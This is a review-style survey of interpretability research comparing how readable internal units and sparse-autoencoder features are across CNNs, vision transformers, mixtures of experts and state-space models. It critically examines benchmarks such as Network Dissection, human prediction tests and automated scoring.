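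Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and found a large drop in both. They also retrained the layers after the rotation. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% for layers retrained on the original channels, so the rotated features were almost as useful to the network. All these rotations were of AlexNet, so they don't show whether the channels of a newer network line up with concepts equally well.

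### Dissecting a vision transformer

Network Dissection needs a spatial map to compare with the outlines, but a vision transformer has a list of tokens. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) builds the map by putting each token's value back in the position of its image patch. To test how much a unit's label depends on the choice of images, the researchers repeated the dissection on new sets of images drawn at random from the original set and recorded how often the unit received its most common label.

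| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |

Network Dissection's labels were most stable on the transformer and least stable on ConvNeXt, even though ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, the type of network the method was designed for. Whether a network uses convolution or attention therefore doesn't predict how stable the labels will be.

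A stable label can also be wrong, and the researchers didn't check the labels' accuracy in this comparison. Their example from ViT-B/16 comes from the last layer, where spatial maps may mean little. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found that units in earlier layers respond to particular parts of an image. One unit in layer 5 responded to a gravel road but not to the lizard standing on it. In the last layer, the maps were nearly uniform. When they applied the classifier to a single patch token from that layer instead of the class token, its accuracy averaged 75.75%, compared with 84.2% normally, so each patch token held information about the whole image. A uniform map can match only concepts that fill the image, such as scenes. If many units have such maps, their labels could be stable without describing the units well.

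The fixed list of concepts may be a greater limitation for networks trained on captions. Ghiasi and colleagues found that some units in a vision transformer trained as part of CLIP respond to ideas such as music or death, which nobody could outline in a photograph.

CLIP-Dissect, the other method in the table, uses CLIP to score how well each image matches each word in a list, which can be 20,000 English words long. It then gives the unit the word whose scores across the images most resemble the unit's activations. This requires neither outlines nor a spatial map. The accuracy of the labels depends on how well CLIP matches images to words, and some labels are hard to check, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic" on ResNet-50.

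Other methods describe units in free text. Hernandez and colleagues introduced such descriptions for vision units in 2022, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) recount in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe a language model's units and scored each description by how well it predicted activations GPT-4 had not seen.

### Generating an image for a unit

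Feature visualization shows people a picture instead of using labels. The software starts with random noise, calculates how to change each pixel to raise the unit's activation, makes a small change, and repeats this thousands of times. Olah and colleagues produced their impossible dog's head this way. Without further constraints, the result is usually a fine-grained, meaningless pattern, so the software also penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring pixels or shifts the image slightly at every step.

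Researchers chose most of these constraints by looking at results from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that the same settings did not suit other networks, and that sometimes even two units in one layer needed different settings. So they wrote a procedure that tunes the settings for each unit separately. It makes the pictures for a unit as varied as possible, so that they can show all of the unit's meanings if it has several, while requiring that the pictures excite the unit at least as strongly as any real photograph.

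This procedure did not produce coherent pictures for vision transformers. Ghiasi and colleagues had published a version for transformers a year earlier. It failed on the vectors that attention uses to compute and apply its weights, but it gave recognizable pictures for the units inside the perceptrons. They suggest that the perceptrons have more room to keep features apart because they have more units, 3,072 per layer in ViT-B/16 against 768 elsewhere. Each perceptron unit also passes through a nonlinear operation separately, which could matter as much as the number of units. Zimmermann and colleagues decided against using this version because it adds strong noise to the picture, which they consider close to a random search for images that excite the unit. When they removed the noise, the pictures became unintelligible again. So in 2023 there was no generally accepted way to visualize a transformer's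 units.

Later work suggests that the older methods are poor on large networks of every kind. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) generated pictures for the output units of five networks. Each output unit stands for one class of object, and they asked CLIP to name the class from the picture. The table gives the share of pictures that CLIP named correctly. MACO is a feature visualization method from 2023. DeepInversion uses statistics stored in batch normalization layers, so it can't run on networks without them.

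| Pictures | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69% | 71% | 66% | 65% | 66% |
| MACO | 13% | 9% | 7% | 4% | 18% |
| DeepInversion | 30% | 10% | cannot run | cannot run | cannot run |
| VITAL | 67% | 59% | 64% | 68% | 56% |

VITAL adjusts the picture until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as they do for real images, rather than exciting the unit as much as possible. The real images are either photographs of the class or the image patches that most excite the unit. For units inside the network, VITAL also uses relevance propagation to give less weight to activations that don't contribute to the unit. In a study, 58 participants rated its pictures well above those of the older methods.

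The improvement comes partly from using real images, so a picture may show what those images have in common as well as what the unit responds to. On ViT-L/16, CLIP recognized VITAL's pictures more often than real photographs, which suggests that typical-looking pictures score higher on the test. Görgün and colleagues leave relevance propagation designed for transformers to future work. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) also visualizes intermediate layers of both convolutional networks and vision transformers, using the older approach of maximizing activation.

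### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues tested understanding more directly. Participants saw nine images that strongly excite a unit and nine that excite it least, then had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, excites the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. The 18 examples were real photographs in one version of the test and generated pictures in the other.

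The nine networks were GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, two versions of ViT-B/32, and three versions of ResNet-50. One ViT and one ResNet were trained as part of CLIP, and another ResNet was trained to resist tiny image changes designed to mislead it. Zimmermann and colleagues picked 767 units at random and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit.

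With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time on every network. ConvNeXt and ViT-B/32 scored below GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that modern models may sacrifice interpretability for accuracy. The evidence for this is limited, because most differences between pairs of networks were not statistically significant, and the team had decided before the study that only a difference of about 10 percentage points would matter in practice.

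Generated pictures helped less than real photographs on every network tested with both. They worked best on GoogLeNet, for which researchers had developed the method, and on the ResNet-50 trained to resist misleading changes. The vision transformers were tested only with real photographs.

People who score well on this test have also learned to recognize a unit's most extreme images, but much less about its usual behaviour. For two of the ResNets, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with new photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which excited it strongly but not extremely. Accuracy fell sharply with real examples and nearly to chance with generated ones.

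### Scoring 835 networks automatically

Testing people is expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced them with software in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (NeurIPS 2024). The software uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For a new photograph q, let s(q, E⁺) be its average similarity to the examples that excite the unit, and s(q, E⁻) its average similarity to the examples that don't. The difference is

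Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).

If q⁺ is the photograph that excites the unit and q⁻ is the one that doesn't, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]),

where σ turns any number into a probability and α is a constant, which they set using a small share of the human results. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

Across individual units, the score's correlation with the 2023 results was 0.80, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to predict which units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 would be easiest and hardest to understand, then tested those units on 236 people. People did much better on the units predicted to be easy than on random ones, and much worse on those predicted to be hard.

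They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Each network's average score was between about 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. Most of the difference between networks came from their hardest units, since the easiest were about equally easy in all of them. Some networks had a distinct group of units with scores close to chance.

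GoogLeNet ranks first on the automatic score, but Network Dissection ranked it behind ResNet and VGG. The two results are compatible because Network Dissection counts the different concepts that appear in one late layer, while the automatic score measures how predictable the average unit is across nearly all layers. A network could have many object detectors near its end and still contain more units that people can't interpret.

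### Guessing by elimination

A participant can pass the two-photograph test without understanding the unit. If the examples that don't excite it include ears of corn, and one of the new photographs shows corn, the participant can correctly choose the other one knowing only that the unit isn't a corn detector.

Colin and colleagues measured the effect of this shortcut in May 2026. They kept the examples that don't excite the unit but replaced those that do with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about it. People should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time on ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (51.3 to 55.9). The test is therefore easier on ResNet-50 even for someone who doesn't know what the unit responds to.

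The published scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. But ViT-B/32 scored 26 to 27 points above its baseline, while ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its own. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from this test can't be used to compare architectures.

The reversal depends on measuring the gain by subtraction. Someone who gets 60% right by elimination can gain at most 40 more percentage points by understanding the unit. On ResNet-50, people gained 23 of the possible 40 points, or 57.5%. On ViT-B/32, they gained 26.4 of the possible 46.4, or 56.9%. Measured as a share of the possible gain, the results for the two networks are practically equal. This evidence doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand than ResNet-50, but it removes the reason for thinking that ViT-B/32 is harder.

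The automatic score allows the same shortcut. If both new photographs are equally similar to the exciting examples, p is still above one half when q⁻ is more similar to the unexciting ones. Colin and colleagues measured baselines for only two networks, so it is unclear how much of the range from 0.80 to 0.91 reflects how easily people can understand the units and how much reflects how easily they can eliminate the wrong answer. GoogLeNet's lead and the link with accuracy are uncertain for the same reason.

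### What training changes within one architecture

The first evidence about training came from Network Dissection, in which Bau and colleagues compared versions of AlexNet trained on different tasks. The version trained to recognize scenes had the most concept detectors, probably because a scene contains many objects. Versions that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One version, trained to add colour to grey pictures, had almost no colour detectors because its input contained no colour. Training the same network from different random starts made little difference.

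Interpretability can also change during a single training run. In the 2024 study, Zimmermann and colleagues scored the interpretability of a ResNet-50 after each of 100 passes through the training images. The average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then fell as accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognize. The architecture stayed the same, so it can't explain the fall, but the score may also have fallen because elimination became harder.

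The main part of Colin and colleagues' study compares six vision transformers. Five are the same size and differ mostly in training, while ViT-S/16 is smaller. Because many units are polysemantic, Colin and colleagues tested features from sparse autoencoders instead. Evidence that such features are easier to understand in vision models is mixed. In blind ratings for *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people judged features in every layer clearly more interpretable than units, but an exploratory test with the 2024 automatic score found no systematic difference.

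Colin and colleagues chose the features that mattered most to an ImageNet classifier trained on each model's activations. For each feature, participants saw a generated picture, nine photographs that strongly excite the feature, and heatmaps showing where it responds. They saw no images that fail to excite the feature, so they couldn't work by elimination. Some participants clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

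Localizability in the table is the score for clicks, based on the brightness of the feature's heatmap at the clicked spot. Average brightness scores 50, and the brightest spot scores 100. Plausibility is how well a description matches the image areas that activate the feature, as measured by CLIP, and the score expected by chance is 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

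| Model | Learned from | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B/16 | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
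| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B/16 scored higher than the four newer models on all three measures of understanding. The 15-point gap between ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 can't come from a difference between convolution and attention, since both use attention. Patch size is also an unlikely explanation, because SigLIP has the same patch size as ViT-B/16 and scored almost as low as DINOv2, whose patches are slightly smaller. Training is the most likely cause. People also felt most confident about DINOv2, even though their clicks and descriptions for it were among the least accurate, so people may think they understand a feature when they don't.

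The best predictor of these scores was locality, meaning how tightly a feature's response is concentrated in one part of the image. Average locality correlated with localizability at 0.91, plausibility at 0.99 and agreement at 0.82. When a feature responds to half the picture, people have to guess what the parts have in common, whereas a small area gives them something definite to point at. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 in localizability. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of locality. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar link among individual units and found none.

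Colin and colleagues used the same RISE heatmaps to measure locality, score the clicks, and choose the image areas for the plausibility score. Agreement, the only one of the three scores that doesn't use a heatmap directly, has the weakest link with locality. When Colin and colleagues scored the clicks with HSIC, the heatmap method from *Making Sense of Dependence*, ViT-B/16 still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S/16 dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The HSIC results support the low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP more strongly than they support the general claim that newer models are harder to understand.

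The choice of images may also favour the models trained on labels. The autoencoders, the classifier and the tests all used photographs from ImageNet, whose categories resemble what the label-trained models learned to recognize. DINOv2 or CLIP may have clear features for things that seldom appear in ImageNet.

Six models are too few to separate these explanations or to rule out a link with accuracy. Colin and colleagues describe interpretability as unrelated to performance because none of the correlations was significant, but with six models a correlation must be above about 0.8 in magnitude to reach significance. Their estimates for ImageNet accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, nearly the same as the correlation across 835 networks in the 2024 study.

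## Which architectural properties make internal features easier or harder to read?

Features are more likely to line up with single units when a network applies a nonlinear operation to each unit separately. Dividing a layer into experts probably helps too, while gating may hurt. Researchers have tested activation functions, gating, width and experts by training comparable networks that differ in these properties, but they mostly used small models and rarely changed only one thing at a time. The evidence on state-space models and on experts in large language models comes from existing models, which also differ in size and training.

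### Privileged axes

A layer's activations are points in a space, and a researcher can describe them using any set of axes, such as one axis per unit. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes a privileged basis if something in the architecture makes it special.

Suppose (1, 0) represents "dog" and (0, 1) represents "car". Rotating the space by 45 degrees turns these into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). In a transformer's residual stream, this rotation doesn't change what the network can compute, because every component apart from normalization reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and a different matrix can undo the rotation. The architecture therefore doesn't favor giving "dog" its own axis.

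A ReLU can encourage a network to align features with individual units, because it acts on each axis separately. It leaves "dog" at (1, 0) and "car" at (0, 1) unchanged. If both are rotated by 45 degrees, the ReLU still leaves "dog" unchanged, but it moves "car" from (-0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71). In the original axes that is (0.5, 0.5), an equal mix of dog and car. The simplest way to keep the two concepts apart is to give each its own axis. GELU has a similar effect because it also acts on each axis separately. Features still may not line up with units, since a network may gain more from storing extra features in superposition.

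By this reasoning, AlexNet's channels and the units inside a transformer's perceptrons have a privileged basis, while the residual stream and the vectors inside attention do not. This fits what Ghiasi and colleagues found: feature visualization gave recognizable pictures for a vision transformer's perceptron units but not for its attention vectors.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares units with sparse autoencoder features in the residual stream. The researchers kept only the most important units or features in each layer and measured how much of the model's behaviour survived, averaging over different numbers kept. Units preserved 61% in a vision transformer trained on labels, 43% in DINOv2 and 32% in CLIP. Features preserved 94%, 85% and 82%. Both conditions used the same networks, so a difference in training can't explain the gap between units and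 features.

In theory, the individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream should have no special significance, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that they do in practice. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, an optimizer widely used to train transformers. Adam scales each parameter's step by the size of that parameter's recent gradients, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. If the first gradient is (3, 1), ordinary gradient descent changes the two parameters in a 3:1 ratio, while Adam changes both by the same amount. If the axes are first rotated so that one points along the gradient, Adam moves in the same direction as gradient descent.

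The online post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* frames the same idea as an experiment. If a network's parameters were rotated before training and the rotation undone afterward, ordinary gradient descent would produce the usual model, but Adam would produce a different one. The researchers at Anthropic also ruled out layer normalization and limited numerical precision as causes. The special axes therefore probably come from training rather than architecture. They aren't necessarily easy to interpret, because an axis can stand out just by having unusually large values.

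### Softmax linear units

In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues tried to make features line up with units more often. They replaced GELU in the perceptrons of language models with a softmax linear unit,

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where x is the list of inputs to all the units in a layer. Large values suppress smaller ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature concentrated in one unit, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged. A feature spread evenly over four units, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

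The researchers trained models with 1 to 64 layers, with and without the change, and picked 60 units at random from each. For each unit, a judge spent one or two minutes reading about 20 text snippets that activated it strongly. The unit counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The judges were some of the paper's authors, but they didn't know which model a unit came from.

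In models with up to 40 layers, the change raised the share of interpretable units from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, which has about 50 billion parameters, the share was 33% without the change and 42% with it. That difference is only five units out of 60 and could easily be chance.

The experiment changed both the activation function and the normalization. With the new activation function alone, the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, so the researchers added an extra layer normalization after it, which restored performance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but ordinary activations scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the one with both changes, so normalization may account for about half the gain.

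The extra normalization also makes the gain harder to interpret. It rescales small values, so a feature that the softmax has shrunk can recover its strength in the next step. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this lets the network keep some features in superposition at low activations, where they are even harder to find. The judges saw only strong activations. The researchers later added a note saying that their measure is probably not a good guide for designing models whose units each have a single meaning.

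### Width and gating in chess models

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained eight-layer language models to predict the next character in records of chess games. Because the board position is known at every move, they could test each perceptron unit in layer 6 as a detector for board properties, such as whether a knight is on a particular square, without relying on human judgement.

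Their coverage score is the average F1 score of the best detector for each property. F1 combines how many of the cases a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. Reconstruction measures how well the units together recover the board. All the models in the table use the same number of parameters per token. Switch is an ordinary mixture of experts, Monet and PEER have many very small experts, and MoE-X is the researchers' own design.

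| Perceptron layer | Coverage | Reconstruction | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.215 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| Dense, gated (GEGLU) | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.209 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| Monet (better of two versions) | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 | 0.214 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |

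The softmax linear unit did worse than GELU here, which supports the later doubts about the 2022 result. The scores have no margins of error, though, so small differences between designs may mean little.

The gated layer had the lowest coverage and the lowest prediction error. Each unit in a gated layer is the product of two readings of the residual stream:

h = GELU(W_gate x) × (W_up x),

where x is the token's vector and the multiplication is done unit by unit. A unit's activation therefore depends on two directions in the stream. The second factor can be negative, so a unit could indicate one property with a large positive value and another with a large negative value. A test that treats each unit as a detector for one property may miss this, which could explain part of the low score. The result matters because gated perceptrons are standard in recent language models, including Llama and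 Qwen.

Width should also make units easier to read, since a layer with more units can represent more features without superposition. When Yang and colleagues widened the perceptrons to 16 times the width of the residual stream, coverage reached 0.53. A sparse autoencoder on a model whose perceptrons were only four times the width of the stream reached 0.45, with a similar total number of parameters. But coverage uses the best unit for each property, which gives wider layers an advantage, as in Network Dissection.

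The evidence on how many units should be active is mixed. In one set of chess experiments, using ReLU or keeping only the strongest activations usually improved coverage, but in the table ReLU has lower coverage than GELU.

### Are experts easier to describe than dense layers?

A mixture of experts could reduce superposition because features handled by separate experts don't share units and so can't interfere. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), using very small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. The dense network used all 20 dimensions together, while the mixture-of-experts networks divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

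The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and this number fell as the number of experts rose. The networks with experts therefore had less superposition, but they recovered the features less accurately than the dense network. This gap narrowed with more experts.

The difference between the dense network and the four-expert network is better evidence than the trend among the expert networks, because the measure averages over experts using routing weights and then divides by the number of experts active at once, which was 1, 2 and 5 in the three expert networks. If the weights add up to one, as the paper's definition implies, this division alone cuts the 20-expert network's score to a fifth. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean having less superposition. Their features needn't line up with units, so the result doesn't show that the units are easier to read.

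The chess models provide more realistic evidence. Switch had higher coverage than the dense GELU model (0.424 against 0.356), with almost the same prediction error. But Switch had eight experts with 2,048 units each, with two experts active at a time, so the test could choose among 16,384 units instead of 4,096. Monet and PEER scored below the dense model, so splitting a layer into many experts isn't enough by itself. Yang and colleagues suggest that the routing in those two designs ties the experts' scores together and prevents the experts from working independently. Using ReLU inside the experts of an ordinary mixture raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 but left coverage about the same.

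The main comparison for large language models is *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), which covers 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and pieces of LaTeX code. For each concept, Herbst, Wermter and Lee trained probes on only the one or more units whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept. In mixture-of-experts models, a probe on a single unit was often nearly perfect, while dense models usually needed several units. Probes worked best on the models with the smallest share of experts active at once.

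Two features of the method favour mixtures of experts. The researchers reported the best component in the whole model for each concept, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts to choose from, whereas a dense model has one perceptron per layer. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. The original examples were half positive and half negative, but routing can change that ratio for an individual expert. If 90% of an expert's tokens contain the concept, a probe that always answers yes gets an F1 score of 0.95.

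Herbst and colleagues also compared OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture of experts, with OLMo-7B, a dense model of similar total size, and again found clearer units in the experts. This makes total size an unlikely explanation. But the two models were trained differently, and the advantages in the test remain, so the evidence that experts in large models have clearer units is still correlational.

### What an expert does

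A researcher can try to describe what a whole expert does rather than interpret single units. One expert in OLMoE, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX. Herbst and colleagues gave a language model the texts on which each expert changed the residual stream most and asked it for a one-sentence description. They then tested whether a language model could use the description to tell texts that activated the expert from texts that activated other experts. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8.

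The researchers tested the descriptions by writing new sentences that should activate a particular expert and make it favour a particular next word. The expert was usually among the top eight contributors to that word. This is a weak test, because OLMoE uses only eight experts per token in each layer, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. The result also estimates each expert's direct contribution rather than measuring the effect of removing it.

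Sparse autoencoders can provide a finer description. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained them on the combined output of the experts in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. This output is a weighted sum, so the strength of an active feature i divides exactly among the experts:

z_i = b_i + Σ_j g_j (w_i · u_j),

where u_j is the output of expert j, g_j is its routing weight, w_i is the direction that the autoencoder reads for the feature, and b_i is a constant. In layer 30, the largest contributor supplied 51% of a feature's positive total on average, although the router's largest weight averaged only 23%.

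Zhuo and colleagues count an expert as dominating a feature if its average share is at least 20%, which is a generous definition. Between 57% and 62% of features had exactly one such expert. An expert's features often had a narrow theme, such as Java code or front-end web code, rather than programming in general.

Other results suggest that the expert is often the wrong component to describe. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked individual units in six models by how strongly they contributed on texts from different domains, such as medicine or mathematics. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of their top 6.25% of units, compared with 15 to 24% for samples from different domains. The units specific to a domain were spread over experts that also served other domains, but 13 to 23% of the experts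 held 66 to 83% of these units, so the experts were partly specialized.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, are more sceptical. A router multiplies a token's vector by a matrix to score the experts, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. Any specialization therefore depends on how the model arranges its vectors, which is no easier to understand in a mixture of experts than in a dense model. In deeper layers, unrelated prompts sometimes activated nearly the same experts, although the experts activated while generating the answers differed.

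The studies may disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues count how often the router selects an expert, whereas Herbst and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues measure how much the expert contributes. An expert could be active on many kinds of text but contribute a lot on only a few. It is unclear whether experts are easier to describe than equally large parts of a dense layer. To find out, someone would have to describe both in the same way and test the descriptions on the full range of activations, not just the strongest.

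### Tokens with very large activations

Large vision transformers often develop a few patch tokens with much longer vectors than the rest. These tokens tend to come from plain parts of the background, and the network seems to use them to store information about the whole image. Other tokens attend to them strongly, so an attention map may show bright specks on empty sky.

Register tokens, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch, remove most of these specks. They give the network somewhere else to store the information, and the network discards them at the end. In controlled comparisons, researchers trained the same networks with and without registers and found that registers made the attention maps smoother.

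Tokens with unusually long activation vectors could also distort the features a sparse autoencoder learns. A vector ten times as long as the others can add a hundred times as much to the squared reconstruction error, so training may devote too much of the dictionary to a few background patches. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, avoided this by scaling all activation vectors to the same length before training. Even after scaling, a feature active on such a token may describe the whole scene, although a heatmap places it on one patch.

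In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that the number of active features varied widely between patches and linked this to tokens with large norms. Registers might make the features easier to describe, but the smoother attention maps aren't enough to show this. Researchers could test it directly by training sparse autoencoders on the same network with and without registers and asking people to interpret the features.

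### Sparse autoencoders on images and text

Sparse autoencoders typically need many more active features to describe an image patch than to describe a token of text. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500 active features per patch for CLIP-B/32, compared with 12 to 74 per token for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The autoencoders captured a similar share of the variation in activations. When the CLIP autoencoders were limited to 64 or 128 active features per token, some features still had several meanings.

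Part of the gap may come from how the models divide their input. CLIP-B/32 cuts an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 handles up to 1,024 tokens. At about 500 active features per patch, a whole image activates about 25,000 features in total, which is within the range of about 12,000 to 76,000 for a full-length text in GPT-2.

This calculation assumes that an image and a 1,024-token text contain about the same amount of information, which nobody has established. A better test would use the same kind of vision transformer with different patch sizes and check whether smaller patches need fewer features. Without settling on a cause, Joseph and colleagues also suggest that images may contain more information at each position, that class tokens and patch tokens may need different settings, and that training methods developed for text may work poorly on images.

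The class token behaves differently from the patches. In the steering paper, Joseph and colleagues found that in CLIP's early layers, the class token had about as few active features as text tokens. From around layer 6 or 7, it had many more, as it gathered information from the image. The number of active features therefore depends on the token type and the layer as well as the model.

The same paper tested whether features give more control over the output than units do. The researchers changed features or units one at a time and counted how many of about 5,000 words CLIP then matched strongly to the image. Changing a quarter of the features produced strong matches to about 550 words, while changing a quarter of the units produced matches to about 50. But the dictionary has 64 times as many features as the layer has units, so the tested units produced more matches each, on average, than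 the tested features did. The features matched more words in total because there were more of them.

A model's training affects which features an autoencoder finds in it. CLIP and DINOv2 are both vision transformers, but Stevens and colleagues found features for particular countries only in CLIP. One CLIP feature, for example, responds to Brazil's flag and to views of Rio de Janeiro. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian images, but it responded most strongly to lamps. The difference is probably because CLIP learned from captions, which often name places.

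Training can also determine whether a patch's features describe that patch. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, connected three vision transformers to a language model and used an autoencoder trained on text to read the image tokens. The token that most strongly activated a concept, such as "cat", lay inside the box around that object 93% of the time for DINOv2 and 70% for I-JEPA, both trained on images alone, but only 20% for CLIP. CLIP did somewhat better with other language models but stayed well behind DINOv2.

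This finding is compatible with the human study by Colin and colleagues, in which people were worse at predicting where DINOv2's features respond than where CLIP's do. A feature can respond in the right place even when people find that place hard to predict, and Kravets and colleagues tested only whether a token describes its own part of the image.

The architecture can also affect what features respond to. Many early features in vision transformers resemble those in convolutional networks, including detectors for curves at particular angles. But *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes an early feature for L-shaped corners that responds only when the corner fits the patch grid, not when it is split between patches. A convolutional filter that slides across the image in small steps wouldn't have this problem.

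### Mamba and Pythia

A state-space model's fixed-size state might force it to combine concepts that a transformer keeps separate. In September 2026, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of this in Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m, a small transformer. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and recorded which features were active on each token halfway through each network. For every Mamba feature m, they then found the Pythia feature p with the greatest overlap,

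J(m, p) = (tokens on which both are active) / (tokens on which either is active).

They call two features aligned if their overlap is above 0.35, and 99.98% of Mamba's features met this threshold. They conclude that the two architectures represent nearly the same concepts.

The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. The best overlaps ranged only from 0.23 to 0.41, and the researchers chose the threshold after seeing this range. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, an overlap of 0.41 means they share about 580. The researchers also report no comparison with chance. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would have an overlap of 0.33. If many of the features are active that often, chance could produce most of the reported alignment. It could also explain why nearly all the best overlaps lie between 0.35 and 0.41, a surprisingly narrow range for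 12,288 distinct concepts.

The dictionaries also differ in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. The larger Pythia dictionary provides more possible matches for each Mamba feature. The smaller Mamba dictionary may also combine unrelated concepts into one feature.

This second effect weakens the paper's evidence that Mamba has trouble with formatting, which rests on a single pair of features. One Mamba feature responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses and hyphens, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited state caused this difference, but they present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that the dictionary size could be responsible.

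An earlier study, *Towards Universality* (2024), compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, which is closer in size. It measured how strongly the two models' feature activations were correlated and also found broad similarity. But Mamba has 24 layers and this Pythia model has 12, so they differ in depth as well as in their use of recurrence or attention. To isolate the effect of recurrence, researchers would need to train both designs on the same text, at the same depth and size, and use equally large dictionaries. They would also need to compare the overlaps with those between two transformers trained from different random starts.

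## Do linear probes read every architecture equally well?

Linear probes can be used on every architecture covered so far, and in a 2024 study they worked about as well on Mamba as on a transformer of similar size. But a probe's score depends heavily on which layer and token the researcher chooses, and the best choice differs between architectures. In one comparison of small language models, probes at the same layer were right 95% of the time on a transformer and 15% of the time on a hybrid with recurrent layers, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Three layers later, probes on the hybrid were right 78% of the time.

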